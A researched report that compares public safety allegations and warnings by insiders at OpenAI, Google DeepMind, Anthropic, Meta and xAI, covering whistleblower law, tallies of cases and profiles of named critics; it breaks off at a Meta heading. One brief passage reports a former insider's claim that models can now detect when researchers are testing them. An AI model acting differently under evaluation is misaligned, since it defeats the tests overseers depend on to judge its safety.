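# Why public allegations by AI company insiders have concentrated at OpenAI

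## The five companies and how their insiders speak in public

Since 2024, insiders (current and former employees) at OpenAI, the maker of ChatGPT, have publicly accused their company of safety failings more often than insiders at Google DeepMind, Anthropic or, on most counts, Meta and xAI have. These five companies are frontier developers, which build the most capable general AI models. Their insiders see test results and internal arguments that nobody outside sees.

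In June 2024, thirteen AI company insiders, eleven from OpenAI and two from Google DeepMind, published an open letter titled *A Right to Warn about Advanced Artificial Intelligence* (Hilton, Kokotajlo, Kumar and colleagues, 2024). They wrote that broad confidentiality agreements kept them from voicing concerns "except to the very companies that may be failing to address these issues". They asked AI companies to drop contract terms that forbid criticism and to let staff take their concerns to boards, regulators and the public. OpenAI responded that it was proud of its safety record and already ran an anonymous "integrity hotline", according to Axios' *OpenAI insiders' call*.

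In September 2026 the researcher Jacob Coxon resigned from Anthropic and wrote on X that Anthropic and OpenAI were "gambling with our lives". More than 100 million people saw the posts overnight, according to Fortune's *'Gambling with our lives'* (2026). While the letter's signers wanted the freedom to criticise their employers, Coxon already felt free to speak and criticised a race between companies.

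### Allegations and warnings

An allegation is an insider's public claim that their own company did something specific that was wrong, unsafe or misleading. Daniel Kokotajlo, one of the letter's signers, made one in 2024 when he told the press about OpenAI's exit paperwork. According to *Congress Can Get AI Whistleblower Protection Right On Its First Try* (Sayidali, Ganz and Koch, 2026), the paperwork put nearly $2 million of his equity at risk unless he promised never to disparage the company.

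A warning is an insider's public statement that AI is dangerous or moving too fast, without alleging a specific failing by the company. Coxon's resignation is an example. He told Mills (2026), in *Scoop*, that he had not seen Anthropic compromise safety to outlast its competitors, though he expected that the pressure to race would result in cut corners.

Counting warnings together with allegations changes the totals a good deal. The 2024 letter accuses no company by name, yet a tally of all public dissent would add eleven people to OpenAI's total because of it. The same tally would count Coxon's posts against Anthropic, where he had worked for four months, but perhaps not against OpenAI, which the posts also named and where he had spent most of the previous three years. The number of warnings also depends heavily on whom a company employs. A careless laboratory may produce none if its staff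 do not fear AI, while a well-run one full of people who do will produce plenty.

Some statements are close to the line between a warning and an allegation. At Anthropic, Evan Hubinger leads alignment science, the research on making AI systems pursue the goals their developers intend. Stanciuc (2026) reported in *An Anthropic researcher quit saying AI labs are gambling with our lives* that Hubinger publicly replied to Coxon that Coxon was correct and that Anthropic had no plan yet. Read strictly, that reply describes an unsolved problem and counts as a warning. It would be an allegation if Anthropic had assured the public that it had a plan.

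### The companies

Staff numbers here are rough, because all of these companies have changed size quickly.

OpenAI began in 2015 as a nonprofit committed to developing AI safely and for the public good. It is now a for-profit company controlled by a nonprofit foundation, with Microsoft among its largest shareholders. It had about 770 employees in late 2023 and several thousand by 2026.

Google DeepMind is the oldest of the specialist laboratories. It started in London in 2010 as DeepMind, which Google bought in 2014 and merged with another of its AI teams in 2023. It now employs several thousand people. Some of its founders worried about AI risk from the start and got Google to promise an ethics board when they sold the company, but its declared aim was to "solve intelligence", and safety was a condition on pursuing that aim.

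Former OpenAI employees founded Anthropic in 2021 and presented it as the more safety-minded alternative. It remains independent, with Amazon and Google as major investors, and has grown from several hundred employees in early 2024 to several thousand. Fortune reported in September 2026 that Anthropic and OpenAI were preparing to go public.

Meta was founded in 2004 as Facebook, for reasons unrelated to AI safety. It is publicly traded, and Mark Zuckerberg holds voting control. Only a small fraction of its tens of thousands of employees build AI models.

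Elon Musk, who co-founded OpenAI, started xAI in 2023, and his rocket company SpaceX acquired it in February 2026. xAI probably has a few thousand employees at most. Musk talked about safety at the launch, but said the company's purpose was to understand the universe.

OpenAI and Anthropic were both founded with a commitment to safety, so such a commitment alone does not explain why insiders accuse some of these companies more often than others.

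### Routes to the public

Insiders have about six ways of getting a claim out, and these differ in how much a reader can check.

- A named statement, such as a post, an interview or a signed letter, lets readers see who is speaking and what that person was in a position to know.
- An anonymous account to a journalist protects the source. Readers have to trust the journalist's vetting, and often cannot tell whether two stories rest on the same person.
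- A leaked document is better evidence than anyone's memory, and leaking one carries the greatest legal danger.
- A lawsuit puts claims on the record, although the person suing usually wants something from the company, and many employment contracts send disputes to private arbitration instead.
- A complaint to a regulator normally stays confidential unless the complainant or someone else reveals it.
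- Testimony to a legislature or a court comes under oath and under questioning, mostly from people who have already gone public.

One person can speak out in several of these ways in a month. Totals therefore depend on whether one counts people, claims or news stories, and the difference can be large for a company with a few persistent critics.

### Contracts and shares

A confidentiality term, or non-disclosure agreement, forbids an employee to reveal company secrets. Nearly all technology companies use them for ordinary reasons, such as keeping rivals from learning how a model was trained. A non-disparagement clause also forbids criticism that reveals no secret. Bullock and Arnold (2025) note in *Protecting AI Whistleblowers* that both kinds of term are common in the industry and often very broad. A court might refuse to enforce one against a genuine whistleblower, but the threat of a lawsuit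 can still keep people quiet, since few want to risk a court case.

Companies often put such terms in an exit agreement, a contract that a departing employee signs in return for severance pay or, at OpenAI until May 2024, to keep equity.

Much of the pay at these companies is equity, meaning shares or share-like units. Employees earn it gradually, a process called vesting, and the part they have already earned is vested equity. Anyone who resigns before their first shares vest gets none. Coxon told Mills that Anthropic requires six months' service before any stock vests, and that he left two months short. He still held equity in OpenAI.

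Vested shares in a private company are hard to sell because they don't trade on a stock exchange. Employees usually wait for the company to arrange a sale to outside investors, often called a tender offer, and the company has a large say in who may sell and how much. A former employee may therefore depend on the company's goodwill for years. People who leave Google or Meta can sell their vested shares on the open market without waiting for the company to arrange a sale.

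### What the law protects

Ordinary whistleblower law mainly protects workers from being punished for reporting illegal acts. *The California Report on Frontier AI Policy* (Bommasani, Singer et al., 2025) points out that this is a problem for AI because a company that releases a model in breach of its own safety policy may have broken no law. California's general statute matters most because so many of these employees work there, and it protects only reports of legal violations.

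Bullock and Arnold describe a hypothetical case in which a company's tests show that its new model, with a little coaxing, will plan cyberattacks capable of causing tens of millions of dollars in damage. The company adds safeguards that its own staff consider easy to bypass, misdescribes the test results in public and releases the model. An employee reports this confidentially to a government agency and loses their job. Bullock and Arnold doubted that the employee would have any remedy under the law as it stood in mid-2025.

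California has since narrowed the gap with SB 53, which Governor Gavin Newsom signed in September 2025 and which took effect in January 2026 (full text in AGORA's *California SB 53 September 2025*, 2025). The statute bars developers from using contracts or threats to stop "covered employees" from reporting a "specific and substantial danger" arising from a catastrophic risk, defined as a risk of more than 50 deaths or serious injuries, or over $1 billion in damage, from a single incident. Covered employees are only those responsible for assessing, managing or addressing the risk of critical safety incidents. If a covered employee shows that a report contributed to their dismissal, the company must prove by clear and convincing evidence that it would have dismissed them anyway. Developers with more than $500 million in annual revenue must also run an anonymous internal reporting channel and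 give the person who reported monthly updates.

All employees, covered or not, can report a breach of SB 53 itself, including materially misleading statements about catastrophic risk. *Whistleblower Protections in SB 53*, by the legal research institute LawAI, counts this among the law's main advances. It also finds large gaps. Contractors, who do much of the safety testing, get no protection, and the state's fine for retaliation is capped at $10,000, a trivial sum for a company of this size. Protection for the employee in Bullock and Arnold's example would still be uncertain, since tens of millions of dollars is far less than a billion.

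For public allegations, the more important limit is on who may receive a report. SB 53 protects disclosures to the state attorney general, federal authorities and responsible people inside the company. It does not protect someone who posts on X or calls a reporter. Protected reports are exempt from California's public records law, and the attorney general will publish only anonymised totals, starting in 2027. If the new channels work, some complaints that would once have become public will stay private, and a company could face fewer public allegations without having changed its conduct.

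In the European Union, too, whistleblower protection covers reports of breaches of the law. The AI Act extends the bloc's general whistleblower rules to breaches of the act. It also gives people a right to complain to a market surveillance authority, as Bommasani and colleagues describe. The European Commission's AI Office opened an anonymous online reporting channel in November 2025.

The United States has no federal whistleblower law specific to AI. Senator Chuck Grassley, a Republican, introduced the AI Whistleblower Protection Act in May 2025 with bipartisan support. It would protect employees who report a "substantial and specific" danger to public safety, public health or national security, even if nobody had broken a law, and employees could not sign away that protection. Those who suffered retaliation could seek reinstatement, double back pay and damages, according to the National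 Whistleblower Center, an advocacy group. Like SB 53, the bill would not protect disclosures to the press.

In June 2026 Grassley and the Democrat Chris Coons offered nearly identical language, now also covering contractors, as an amendment to the annual defence bill, which Congress treats as must-pass. By mid-October the full House and the Senate Armed Services Committee had each passed a version of the bill (Cooper and Burke, 2026, *Important Asia Provisions in the House and Senate 2027 National Defense Authorization Act*), but the two chambers had yet to agree on a final text. In September, Republican senators blocked attempts to fast-track two other AI safety bills (Lau, Frame and colleagues, 2026, *September 2026 US Tech Policy Roundup*). Congress could also reduce the existing protection. A draft covered in Roll Call's *Bipartisan AI draft proposes three-year preemption of state laws*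 (2026) would override state AI laws for three years, and SB 53, by its own terms, does not apply where federal law pre-empts it.

Weak legal protection helps to explain why insiders at any company hesitate to speak, but where the same law applies to all five companies, it cannot by itself explain why OpenAI draws more allegations than the rest. The legal differences that do exist do little to explain it either. In January 2026 LawAI could identify only OpenAI as publicly known to meet SB 53's definition of a large developer, so the full set of duties may at first have bound OpenAI alone, but allegations had begun to accumulate there more than a year earlier. Many Google DeepMind employees work in London under a 1998 British statute that covers dangers to health and safety as well as crimes. If that statute made any difference, it should have made them readier to speak than Californians.

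The cause must be something that differs between the companies. Writers on the subject have proposed five explanations, and more than one may be true.

- OpenAI behaved worse than its rivals, so its insiders had more to report.
- OpenAI hired unusually many people who cared about safety, and they objected to things that staff elsewhere would have let pass.
- OpenAI's exit agreements, which should have kept leavers quiet, angered them and became a scandal in their own right.
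- Governance crises, above all the board's brief removal of chief executive Sam Altman in November 2023, broke trust inside the company and pushed private disputes into the open.
- The pattern is partly a selection effect, a distortion that arises because the cases people see are not a fair sample of the cases that exist: the public hears only from insiders who can afford to speak and whom journalists want to quote, and OpenAI had more of both.

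## How many allegations have come from each company

Nobody keeps a complete record of what AI insiders have said about their employers. The belief that OpenAI draws most of the complaints rests partly on journalists' impressions. For example, Nolan (2026) wrote in *Anthropic researcher resigns, warning that AI companies are “gambling with our lives”* that Anthropic had "largely avoided these rebukes". Partial counts support the belief for 2024, but only in part for 2025.

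### The AI Whistleblower Initiative's collection

The AI Whistleblower Initiative (AIWI) helps people inside AI companies find legal advice before they speak out, and has published the closest thing to a database of whistleblowing cases. Its researchers looked for every known case at leading AI and technology companies and found more than 70. By March 2026 they had published 22 and said more would follow. They worked from public material and asked the whistleblowers to check the write-ups, but did not contact the companies.

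Six of the 22 cases concern people known by name. The only one of the six involving OpenAI is that of Daniel Kokotajlo and the other signers of the 2024 open letter, and it also involves Google DeepMind. Two concern Google before it merged its AI teams (Jack Poulson in 2018 and Timnit Gebru in 2020), and Meta, Microsoft and Tesla have one each. If these six were the only cases, Google would have the most.

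The other sixteen cases rest mainly on anonymous sources who spoke to journalists between March 2025 and February 2026. OpenAI has the most, followed closely by xAI, but AIWI's counts differ. Its summary lists six cases for OpenAI and five for xAI. The individual entries in its *Anonymous Sources* include seven for OpenAI, six for xAI, two for Meta and one for Anthropic, and only these figures add up to sixteen. None of the cases concerns Google DeepMind.

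The named and anonymous cases involve different companies because AIWI chose them differently. The named cases go back to 2018 and cover any large technology company, so they include cases about a car maker's driver-assistance software and a censored search engine. The anonymous ones cover a single year at four frontier developers. The six do not include Jan Leike, who led OpenAI's work on controlling future AI systems and publicly accused the company of neglecting safety when he resigned in May 2024. A collection of every public accusation would include him, though one limited to people who took evidence to a regulator might not.

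A fair comparison between companies also means excluding four of the anonymous cases. An allegation, as defined earlier, has to come from an insider at the company concerned. Two of the six xAI cases came from outsiders: a former Pentagon official criticised the award of a defence contract to xAI, and federal workers described how the US government was using xAI's chatbot, Grok. One of OpenAI's seven cases, about subpoenas the company sent to its critics, came mostly from the nonprofits that received them. The Anthropic case is mainly about what the Pentagon demanded of Anthropic. These exclusions leave OpenAI with six cases, xAI with four, Meta with two and Anthropic with none.

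Two more cases are doubtful as safety cases. One OpenAI case is about delays to the company's data centres, and one xAI case is largely about working conditions and the departure of founders. Excluding these as well leaves OpenAI with five cases and xAI with three. OpenAI is ahead of xAI in every version of the count, but never by more than two cases.

Counting people instead puts xAI ahead of OpenAI. More than 30 current and former workers spoke to Business Insider for one xAI story, and more than half a dozen spoke to the Washington Post for another, for a total of at least 37 if nobody spoke to both. The OpenAI stories that give a number add up to 16 people. That total excludes a Wall Street Journal account of Sam Altman's conduct, based on more than 250 interviews, because nobody outside the newspaper knows how many of the people interviewed accused him of anything.

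Counting news stories would be even worse. AIWI lists three outlets for the report that OpenAI had built a custom version of ChatGPT to trace leaks, but all their coverage comes from one anonymous source.

The collection has nothing after February 2026, so it misses Jacob Coxon's resignation from Anthropic and OpenAI's October dispute with three of its safety researchers. It cannot show whether the pattern weakened in the second half of the year.

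### The signers of the 2024 letter

*A Right to Warn about Advanced Artificial Intelligence* has eleven signers from OpenAI and two from Google DeepMind. OpenAI's 85% share makes the concentration look very strong.

However, it is safer to treat the letter as one event that began among former OpenAI staff than to count its thirteen signatures as separate pieces of evidence. Kokotajlo, who had just left OpenAI, was one of the organisers, and people who organise a letter ask the colleagues they know. A former DeepMind researcher with the same concerns might have gathered a very different list.

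The letter is also a weak source of allegations, since it accuses no company by name. Platformer's *What aren't the OpenAI whistleblowers saying?* noted that it came with little detail. In the New York Times article that accompanied the letter, Platformer found only one specific complaint from Kokotajlo, which was that some employees believed Microsoft had released a version of GPT-4 without proper testing. Microsoft denied it, and the complaint was about Microsoft rather than OpenAI. The confidentiality agreements that the signers complained about may explain the lack of detail.

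Which signers gave their names is more informative. All four who still worked at OpenAI stayed anonymous, as did two former OpenAI employees. Neel Nanda, the only signer still at Google DeepMind, gave his name. Perhaps OpenAI's staff felt more exposed, though a single signer at DeepMind is weak evidence.

In July 2026, employees of frontier developers, including senior researchers at OpenAI, Meta and Anthropic, signed a much larger letter asking for tools to slow the automation of AI research. Nolan reported more than 1,300 signers, while another article in Fortune (2026) a day later reported more than 1,100. If each signature were counted as a complaint against the signer's employer, the complaints from this one letter would outnumber all others from the previous two years.

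### Named insiders, by company and date

The table below lists insiders who chose to make an allegation about their company's AI work under their own names. It leaves out people who only signed a joint letter. Each person appears once, under the date of a qualifying statement.

| Half-year | OpenAI | Google DeepMind | Anthropic | Meta | xAI |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Jan–Jun 2024 | Jan Leike (May), Daniel Kokotajlo (May), Leopold Aschenbrenner (June) | | | | |
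| Jul–Dec 2024 | William Saunders (Sept), Suchir Balaji (Oct) | | | | |
| Jan–Jun 2025 | Miles Brundage (March) | | | | |
| Jul–Dec 2025 | Joshua Achiam (Oct), Steven Adler (Oct) | | | | |
| Jan–Jun 2026 | Zoë Hitzig (Feb), Caitlin Kalinowski (March) | | | Yann LeCun (Jan) | |
| Jul–Dec 2026 | David Robinson (Oct), Mikita Balesni (Oct), Tomek Korbak (Oct), Jasmine Wang (Oct) | | | | |

That makes fourteen people at OpenAI and one at Meta. Most of them spoke where anyone can check their words. Saunders testified to a Senate subcommittee, Balaji gave an interview to the New York Times, Adler and Hitzig wrote essays for the same paper, Aschenbrenner talked to the podcaster Dwarkesh Patel, and Brundage posted on X. LeCun, until recently Meta's chief AI scientist, told the Financial Times that test results for the company's Llama 4 models had been "fudged a little bit".

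The table covers the better-known cases, so an empty cell does not mean there were no allegations. The table is probably least complete for Google DeepMind, Meta and xAI, particularly in late 2026. Still, even if it omits no cases at OpenAI, it would have to omit thirteen at the other four companies for OpenAI's share to fall to half.

Including some of the entries was a matter of judgement. Balaji's complaint was about copyright, Hitzig's about advertising and Achiam's about the subpoenas. A table limited to safety complaints would drop all three and LeCun, leaving eleven people at OpenAI and nobody at other companies.

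A looser rule would add two more people, both from OpenAI, though neither set out to accuse the company in public. Tom Cunningham, an economist, criticised the company's handling of research on AI's economic effects in a parting message to colleagues, which WIRED later reported. OpenAI dismissed Ryan Beiermeister, a safety executive, after she opposed a plan to allow pornographic content on ChatGPT, as CNN (2026) recounted from a Wall Street Journal report. She and the company disagree about why.

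One dispute can also produce several entries. OpenAI fired Balesni, Korbak and Wang together in October 2026 for what it called a breach of trust over sensitive information. The Associated Press reported in *OpenAI fires 3 safety researchers in dispute over AI risks* (2026) that the three reject this account and accuse the company of putting its own interests before safety. OpenAI says the dismissals "were not about safety concerns or speaking out". Counting disputes instead of people would combine their three entries into one and reduce OpenAI's total to twelve.

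Robinson's case is separate, as far as anyone has reported. After three and a half years at OpenAI, he wrote in The Atlantic that the company's "culture is broken". *OpenAI safety staffer quits, urges nuclear-style safeguards* (Constantin, 2026) covered the essay, as did Business Insider and TechCrunch. Bot Mutiny's *OpenAI Safety Employee Resigns, Saying the Company's 'Culture Is Broken'* (2026) then summarised TechCrunch's version. Tallying allegations by news story would count this one at least four times.

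### Warnings

Applying the same rules to warnings produces a very different table. It includes the signers of the 2024 letter. It leaves out people already in the first table, as well as the July 2026 letter, which is excluded because of its size.

| Date | OpenAI | Google DeepMind | Anthropic |
|---|---|---|---|
| June 2024 | Jacob Hilton, Carroll Wainwright, Daniel Ziegler | Ramana Kumar, Neel Nanda | |
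| Feb 2026 | | | Mrinank Sharma |
| Sept 2026 | Jacob Coxon | | Jacob Coxon, Evan Hubinger, Samuel Marks |

Four people are named from OpenAI and four from Anthropic, and all the Anthropic cases date from 2026. Sharma led a team working on safeguards. According to Entrepreneur's *AI Researchers Are Quitting OpenAI and Anthropic*, he wrote on leaving that "the world is in peril" but gave no specific reason for his departure. Hubinger and Marks still worked at Anthropic when they publicly backed parts of what Coxon had said.

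Coxon appears twice because he had worked at both companies and criticised both. "Neither company is acting responsibly," he wrote.

Departures alone are a poor guide to either kind of statement. 不懂经 (2026), in *为什么顶尖的AI研究员，开始纷纷叛逃自己所在的公司？*, summarised a New York Magazine feature on eight people who had left OpenAI, Anthropic and Google DeepMind. Some feared losing control of the technology, some objected to military work, and some thought they could study unemployment better from outside. Despite its title, *The People Who Built These Systems Are Leaving Over Safety Concerns* (2026), an unsigned web page, attributes the exits of xAI's founders to poor leadership, with no direct link to safety.

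### Allegations per employee

Other things being equal, a larger company should have more critics. Dividing the number of allegations by the number of staff corrects for this, but the companies do not publish regular headcounts. The only dated figure precise enough to use is for OpenAI, which had about 770 employees in late 2023.

Three named people accused OpenAI in the first half of 2024, or 3.9 per thousand employees (3 ÷ 770). The letter had 11 signers from OpenAI, or 14.3 per thousand (11 ÷ 770). Both rates are somewhat too high, because OpenAI was growing quickly and the headcount would not include several of these people, who had already left.

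Anthropic's small size alone does not seem to explain why it was quiet in 2024. If it had 400 employees early that year, about six would have signed the letter at OpenAI's rate (14.3 × 0.4 = 5.7). None did, although one signatory, Nanda, had once worked there. The difference looks real, even allowing for the letter's origins among former OpenAI staff.

Named allegations are weaker evidence of a difference between the two companies. At OpenAI's rate, a company of 400 people would have produced only 1.6 in those six months. If people speak up independently of one another, such a company would have about a one in five chance of producing none, so Anthropic's empty cell for early 2024 could easily be chance. The case for a difference in named allegations depends on Anthropic's cells staying empty for the next two years, while it grew to several thousand people.

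Google DeepMind was already larger than OpenAI in 2024 and had only two signers, so its rate was even lower. If it had 2,000 employees, its rate would have been one signer per thousand, compared with fourteen per thousand at OpenAI.

The comparison with xAI has to use the anonymous cases from March 2025 to February 2026. After the sorting above, OpenAI has six and xAI has four, so xAI's rate is higher if its staff was less than two-thirds the size of OpenAI's (4 ÷ 6 = 0.67). For illustration, if OpenAI had 4,000 people and xAI had 2,000, the rates would be 1.5 and 2.0 cases per thousand. If xAI had 3,000, its rate would be 1.3, lower than OpenAI's. With AIWI's unsorted entries, seven for OpenAI and six for xAI, xAI's rate is higher if its staff was less than 86% of the size of OpenAI's.

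Counting the anonymous sources gives a clearer answer. There were at least 37 at xAI and 16 at OpenAI, so xAI had more sources per employee unless it had over 2.3 times as many staff as OpenAI (37 ÷ 16), which it almost certainly did not. This comparison depends on who counts as staff. Many of xAI's critics were annotation workers, who label data for training, and some had worked at X, the social network that Musk merged into xAI in March 2025. Adding all of X's employees and every annotator to xAI's headcount would lower its rate.

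So xAI probably had more anonymous critics per employee than OpenAI that year, but OpenAI had more named critics per employee on any plausible estimate of headcount.

OpenAI's number of accusers per employee has fallen. Four named people accused the company in the second half of 2026, one more than in early 2024, but by then it had several thousand employees. If it had 4,000, the rate was one per thousand, about a quarter of the early 2024 rate.

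The whole workforce may be the wrong denominator, since most employees never see a safety test. In August 2024 Kokotajlo told Fortune (2024) that about 30 people at OpenAI had been working on the safety of future, more general AI, and about 16 were left. If all three of that year's early accusers came from this group, about one in ten of its members had publicly accused the company within six months. No comparable figure exists for the other companies.

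### What there is to explain

In 2024 the allegations were heavily concentrated at OpenAI, the source of all five named allegations in the table and eleven of the letter's thirteen signers. Differences in company size do not explain the gap with Google DeepMind or, at least for the letter, with Anthropic. Explaining this concentration therefore requires identifying what set OpenAI apart from those two companies in particular.

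Between March 2025 and February 2026, complaints were concentrated at OpenAI and xAI, and xAI may well have had more for its size. The puzzle for that year is why OpenAI's critics often gave their names while xAI's hardly ever did, and why so few insiders of any kind came forward at Google DeepMind and Anthropic.

The evidence is thinner from March 2026 onward because no systematic collection covers those months. All five named allegations in the table from that period came from OpenAI, while Anthropic's insiders issued most of the named warnings. Unless the missing cases would change this pattern, concern about AI spread to other companies in 2026 much faster than specific accusations did.

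## What insiders have alleged at Google DeepMind, Anthropic, Meta and xAI

Named accusations spread beyond OpenAI in 2026, mainly to Google DeepMind. Between July and October, three people left the company and publicly accused Google of supplying AI to armed forces without proper safeguards. The earlier table of better-known cases does not include them or a researcher who criticised Anthropic in November.

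### Google DeepMind

Google's AI staff had a history of public dissent, including allegations by two researchers who worked outside DeepMind. Jack Poulson, a research scientist, resigned in 2018 over Dragonfly, a project to build a censored search engine for China. Google called the project exploratory and later dropped it. Timnit Gebru, who co-led an AI ethics team, lost her job in December 2020 after a dispute over a paper on the risks of large language models. She said Google had fired her, and Google said it had accepted her resignation.

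Alex Turner was a safety researcher at Google DeepMind. In July 2026 he published *Why I Left Google DeepMind*, an account of how he tried to stop Google from selling AI to the Pentagon for classified work without firm limits. In his own time he had written a framework of red lines and oversight rules for government contracts, and experts in military and surveillance law had reviewed it. He then looked for someone powerful enough to get Google to adopt it.

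Turner's best hope was Jeff Dean, Google's thirtieth employee and a co-lead of its Gemini models. Dean and Demis Hassabis, DeepMind's chief executive, had both signed a public pledge in 2018 not to support the development or use of lethal autonomous weapons. In a shorter version of the story for Transformer, an AI news site, Turner says he persuaded Dean to co-sign a court brief backing Anthropic in its dispute with the Pentagon. He also had lunch with Dean, hoping Dean would threaten to leave if Google signed, but the deal went ahead.

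As a last attempt, Turner messaged Hassabis, who told him to send the framework to two senior policy staff. According to *Why I Left Google DeepMind*, they did not attend to it until Google had signed. Turner resigned.

Some of Turner's allegations are easier to check than others. Hassabis said that "nothing's changed about our principles", although he had co-authored the 2025 post that removed a ban on weapons from Google's AI Principles. Both the remark and the post are public, and removing a ban is a change on any ordinary reading. But readers have only Turner's word for what happened to the framework. He tells them that they "can't verify my characterizations" and should weight his claims accordingly, and says he cut material that would have supported his case.

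Turner also judged that Google's contract restrictions were "even weaker than OpenAI's". According to a BBC report relayed by 王 (2026) in *我为自己的工作感到羞耻*, the contract lets the Pentagon use Google's models for any lawful government purpose, but adds that they should not be used for domestic mass surveillance or autonomous weapons without appropriate human oversight and control. Judging by those terms, the OECD's *Google DeepMind Researcher Resigns Over Unrestricted Pentagon AI Deal* (2026), an AI-generated entry in a database of AI incidents, is wrong to describe a contract with no restrictions on autonomous weapons or surveillance.

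The value of that sentence is disputed because it leaves both uses open as long as somebody considers the oversight appropriate, and Google may have no say in the matter. Andreas Kirsch, an AI researcher who resigned from Google DeepMind in early October, told the BBC that Google seemed to have no right to control or veto what the Pentagon did with its AI, and seemed to know little about how the Pentagon was deploying it. The word "seemed" suggests that Kirsch was inferring the limits of Google's power rather than describing a clause he had read. He considered Google's governance too weak for AI to be used safely in classified settings or for superintelligence to be developed safely later on.

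Sofia Liguori, a research engineer in London, resigned later the same month. *Google DeepMind Engineer Resigns in Protest of Pentagon Contract* (Biddle, 2026) reports that she had joined in 2023 to work on routing power more efficiently through electrical grids. Her doubts began with Project Nimbus, under which Google supplies AI tools to Israel's military and weapons manufacturers. The day after Google announced the Pentagon contract in April, she stopped working, using sick leave and holiday.

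Liguori accuses Google of betraying its declared values through particular contracts. In her resignation letter, she also warned that the race to deploy agentic AI (systems that carry out tasks on their own) is "a terrible idea" in present-day society. That warning would apply to all five frontier developers.

She spoke to the BBC despite contractual restrictions that, she said, in principle barred her from criticising Google for the rest of her life. She also described colleagues who feared retaliation and felt watched. If she described the restrictions accurately, Google's insiders, like OpenAI's, have had a contractual reason to stay silent.

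Google told the BBC that it reviews government contracts through a consistent process that covers its AI Principles, and that it gives staff safe channels for raising concerns and has strict policies against retaliation. The statement addresses Liguori's point about fear, at least on paper, but not Kirsch's point about the veto.

Opposition to the agreement went well beyond the people who left. About 600 Google employees objected to it, according to *'I Couldn't Stay In Good Conscience'* (Kanchwala, 2026). A Google director had also resigned over the Pentagon contracts by June, according to *'Google Management Has Lost Its Moral Compass'* (Collins, 2026). These reports don't justify adding hundreds of entries to DeepMind's total, because most of Google's well over 100,000 employees work outside DeepMind and an objection to a policy is weaker evidence than a first-hand account of how managers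 handled it.

Josh Engels, Bilal Chughtai and a third employee left Google DeepMind in September 2026. That month, Mills wrote that researchers, particularly from Google, had been resigning over safety. Their departures alone do not count as allegations.

### Anthropic

Anthropic's insiders have mostly criticised the direction of the company and the industry. Mrinank Sharma, a safeguards researcher who left in February 2026, reprinted his resignation letter in *Why I Left Anthropic*. Much of the letter is about a world facing several crises at once, and it ends with a poem. Landymore called the letter "painfully devoid of specifics" in *Doom and Gloom*.

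Sharma came close to an allegation in one line, writing that within the organisation "we constantly face pressures to set aside what matters most". In a footnote he named two internal documents in which he had discussed this in more detail, one of them about strengthening Anthropic's safety mission through "internal transparency and accountability". He said he would like to share them but that confidentiality agreements prevented it. Nobody outside the company can tell whether they contain serious accusations or only general worries about incentives.

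In the rest of the letter, Sharma writes that he developed defences against AI-assisted bioterrorism and saw them go into production. He also thanks his colleagues for their willingness to make difficult decisions. These passages do not describe a company that ignored its safety staff, so the letter is best classed as a warning.

Jacob Coxon's resignation in September attracted far more attention. He told Mills that he had worked at Anthropic for four months. A Fortune headline refers to three years "at the lab", but the Associated Press article under it explains that this covers his research at both Anthropic and OpenAI. The News International's *Anthropic insider’s viral resignation reaches congress* (2026) also gives three years for the two companies together.

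In the interview with Mills, Coxon reported no compromises on safety at Anthropic but criticised its outlook. He described what "sometimes feels like" excessive paranoia about OpenAI and China, which could help people at Anthropic justify pushing ahead. He also said that models can now detect when researchers are testing them. This is a reason to doubt safety tests at every frontier developer.

On October 5 Coxon testified to the New York City Council alongside other former insiders. ABC News' *AI industry insiders voice alarms to NYC council* (2026) quotes him as saying that the companies "run on a startup mindset" of moving fast and fixing things later. He thought it more likely than not that humanity would lose control of AI on its current path. The startup remark was harsher than anything he had told Mills about Anthropic, but it was about "the companies" in general, so it remains a warning.

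The industry's response was unusually friendly. Within days of his resignation, the heads of Anthropic, OpenAI and xAI all said they agreed that AI development needed to slow down. They could endorse such a warning without admitting that their own companies had done anything wrong. An accusation about a particular test or release would have been harder to agree with.

Ivan Vendrov held a junior role at Anthropic from late 2022 to spring 2023, when it had about forty people in its office. In *Some Memories of Early Anthropic* (Vendrov, 2026), published in October, he recalls that when he joined, a recruiter asked him to pledge two-thirds of his equity to charity and left it unclear whether the job offer depended on his saying yes. He also says he had expected to help decide how Anthropic's models could do the most good, but found that the company had mostly settled on projects such as automating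 customer support, which would pay for larger models.

Vendrov also remembers leaders who responded well to criticism, and insists that he is not describing what Anthropic is like. He chose emotionally intense moments partly because sharing them did not violate the spirit of his confidentiality agreements. Former employees under such agreements can discuss their feelings more freely than decisions. The public record may therefore contain fewer allegations, relative to warnings and personal impressions, than it would without these agreements.

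Shaya Zarkesh came closest to a named safety allegation. He joined Anthropic in October 2024, worked on training models to operate computers and later led a team that built internal research infrastructure. He left in about August 2026. In November he published *A Letter to My Former Colleagues* (Zarkesh, 2026), in which he wrote that safety policies had "given way in the name of competitive pressures" and gave two examples.

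The first was Anthropic's removal, in February 2026, of a commitment in its published safety policy to unilaterally pause the development of more capable models under certain conditions. The second concerned zero data retention, an arrangement in which an AI company keeps no record of what a business customer sends to its models, which leaves the company with less information when it investigates misuse. Anthropic had decided to end the arrangement, then reversed the decision.

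Both reversals were already public, so readers do not have to take Zarkesh's word for them. He adds an insider's view of the motive. He ran an infrastructure team and was probably not present for either decision, but his explanation for the reversal on the pause is close to Anthropic's own argument that stopping alone would not help if its competitors carried on. Zarkesh and Anthropic disagree more about whether competition was a good enough reason than about what happened.

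In the rest of the letter, Zarkesh says he believes Anthropic has sped up the AI race by advancing the technology, putting pressure on OpenAI and Google, and helping Chinese developers, who train their models on the outputs of stronger ones. He also thinks its hostile view of rivals has made cooperation harder. Anthropic justifies building dangerous technology partly by saying that others would handle it worse, which in his view gives it a reason to keep thinking badly of them. Coxon had made much the same complaint about paranoia two months earlier. Their agreement is some evidence that the attitude is real, but Zarkesh wrote after hundreds of conversations with people in the field and may have picked up the idea from them.

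He also credited Anthropic, his former employer, with bringing in external evaluators, delaying the training of its next frontier model and moving a substantial number of researchers from capabilities to safety. He described its chief executive, Dario Amodei, as driven by "immense care for the world". It is hard to find an OpenAI critic who has written about Sam Altman in this way.

In November, *Inside Anthropic's culture clash* (Nolan, 2026) also reported anonymous criticism of Anthropic. Three former employees and two people familiar with the company said it had at times struggled to keep its safety-conscious culture as it grew to more than 5,000 people and prepared to go public. Anthropic replied that it remained true to its vision and wanted AI companies to compete on safety. The criticism is too general to confirm or refute because it doesn't identify any test that Anthropic skipped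 or decision that it got wrong.

The most damaging quotation in the same article came from Steven Adler, a former OpenAI employee and not an Anthropic insider, who said that many researchers he knew considered Anthropic "the most likely company to get everyone killed".

### Meta

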